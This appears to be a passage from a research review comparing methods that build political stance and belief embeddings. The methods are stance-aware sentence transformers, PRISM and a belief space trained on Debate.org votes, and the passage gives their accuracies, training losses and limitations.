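In 2024, Vahid Ghafouri, Jose Such and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil retrained encoders directly on stance labels to separate opposing opinions on the same subject, calling the results stance-aware sentence transformers. In Blair and colleagues' comparison, the stance-aware encoder averaged 58.5% on natural triplets, less than a percentage point above all-mpnet-base-v2. On the chatbot survey it scored 36.4%, well below chance. The subject of that survey may not divide people clearly into for and against.

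Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, instead built an embedding in which each number measures political slant on a named topic. The method has four steps:

- It groups news articles by subject and keeps the groups in which the political ratings of the articles' outlets vary most.
- A language model reads samples from each group and describes the typical left-wing and right-wing positions.
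- A second model learns to score how well an article matches each description, using the outlet's rating as the label.
- For the topics most relevant to an article, the embedding records the right-wing score minus the left-wing score. All other topics get zero.

A classifier trained on these embeddings predicted the ratings of news articles with 86.1% accuracy on one collection, compared with 51.3% for the next-best method. On a second collection, accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary encoder and 85.7% for a political model that had already been trained on that collection.

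Much of the political structure in this embedding comes from the labels. The method defines every dimension to run from left to right, so the embedding can't reveal a disagreement that doesn't follow the left-right divide. The labels also describe outlets, not articles, so house style could again account for some of the accuracy, especially on the second collection, which has only 13 outlets.

The way the method chooses topics is also questionable, because variation in the ratings shows that outlets on both sides covered a subject, not that they disagreed about it. If five left-wing and five right-wing outlets all report the path of a hurricane, the ratings vary as much as possible. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions may mix topic with stance. They tested the method only on English-language news from American outlets and did not examine how well it works over time.

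### Training on who votes with whom

None of these methods uses people's votes to learn which issues go together. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used such votes to build what they call a belief space. Their data come from Debate.org, where people argued for or against propositions and others voted on them. The data cover nearly 60,000 propositions and 40,280 users between 2007 and 2018.

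They turned each vote into a sentence, such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified." They then formed triplets from a belief $a$, a belief $p$ that some of the same users held, and a belief $n$ that was either the opposite of $a$ or one that users on the opposite side held. The more users held two beliefs together, the more often the pair appeared as $a$ and $p$. They retrained a version of Reimers and Gurevych's encoder to minimize

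$$\max\left(\|a-p\|-\|a-n\|+5,\ 0\right)$$

If $p$ is 20 from $a$ and $n$ is 22 from $a$, the loss is 3. It reaches zero once $n$ is at least 5 further from $a$ than $p$ is.

This training can link wages and abortion, as in the earlier example. If users who want a higher minimum wage also vote for access to abortion, training moves the two beliefs closer together even though the sentences have nothing in common. When some users combine two beliefs and others don't, the pair can serve as both a positive and a negative example, so the distance between them reflects how common each combination is.

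Retraining raised the share of triplets that the encoder ordered correctly from 0.376 to 0.674 on debates left out of training. The score before retraining was worse than guessing, probably because a belief and its opposite are worded the same except for "agree" and "disagree". The retrained encoder scored 0.946 on the training debates, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to them.

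Retraining also changed the shape of the space. Before it, the most visible division was between sentences beginning "I agree" and those beginning "I disagree", whatever the belief. Afterward, the two kinds of sentence overlapped, and beliefs about God and abortion each formed two clusters containing both kinds. Lee and colleagues also placed each user at the average position of their beliefs. On maps of the retrained space, Republicans and Democrats separated along the first principal component, as did Christians and atheists. Neither pair separated clearly in the original encoder's space.

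The training didn't use users' party, which they had reported separately, so this is better evidence than a probe trained on party labels would provide. But the maps include users whose votes contributed to the training. For 48 major issues, Lee and colleagues also compared the distance between supporters and opponents with the gap between the parties' levels of support. The correlation was 0.63, so the distances account for about 39% of the variation in partisan division.

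Along with this improvement, the encoder became worse at measuring ordinary textual similarity, and its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.877 to 0.718. Some loss is unavoidable if the distances are to reflect which beliefs people hold together, because beliefs held by the same people often differ in meaning.

### Predicting new votes

A belief space should help predict how someone will vote in a debate the encoder has never seen. Lee and colleagues measured the distance from a user's average position to the belief for each side and predicted that the user would choose the closer one. These predictions were right 59.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the original encoder and 53.2% for always choosing the more common side. Retraining therefore added 30 points on triplets but only 2.5 points in predicting votes. Blair and colleagues found the same pattern, with a gain of 32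 points on hard triplets and 3.4 on natural ones.

Part of the difficulty is the data. Most users voted in few debates, and many of the debates were about things like whether Batman could beat Spider-Man. Predictions were better for debates on religion and philosophy than for those on sports and games. They were also more reliable when one side was much closer to the user. Lee and colleagues define

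$$d^*=\frac{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}{d_{\min}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the distances to the closer and further belief. If the distances are 10 and 25, $d^*$ is 1.5, and users nearly always chose the closer belief in such cases. When $d^*$ was near zero, they chose it about half the time. The size of the difference is therefore a useful sign of when to trust a prediction.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well the space works for new people and later debates. Accuracy was 56.7% for users whose votes weren't used in training, and 57.4% when they trained on debates up to October 2015 and tested on later ones. These tests used different sets of users and debates, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the original encoder's 56.5%, but they make a large improvement unlikely. Accuracy was 60.0% when political debates were excluded, so the method does not depend only on partisan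 issues.

Of the three approaches, this one depends most on its labels for its dimensions. The links between issues come partly from the votes of mostly American users, and the study has no data from other countries to test those links. In a country like Hungary, where social and economic views combine differently, the space would probably place some beliefs in the wrong order. Researchers could test this directly by training one encoder on American votes and another on Hungarian votes, using translations of the same propositions, and comparing the distances between social and economic beliefs.
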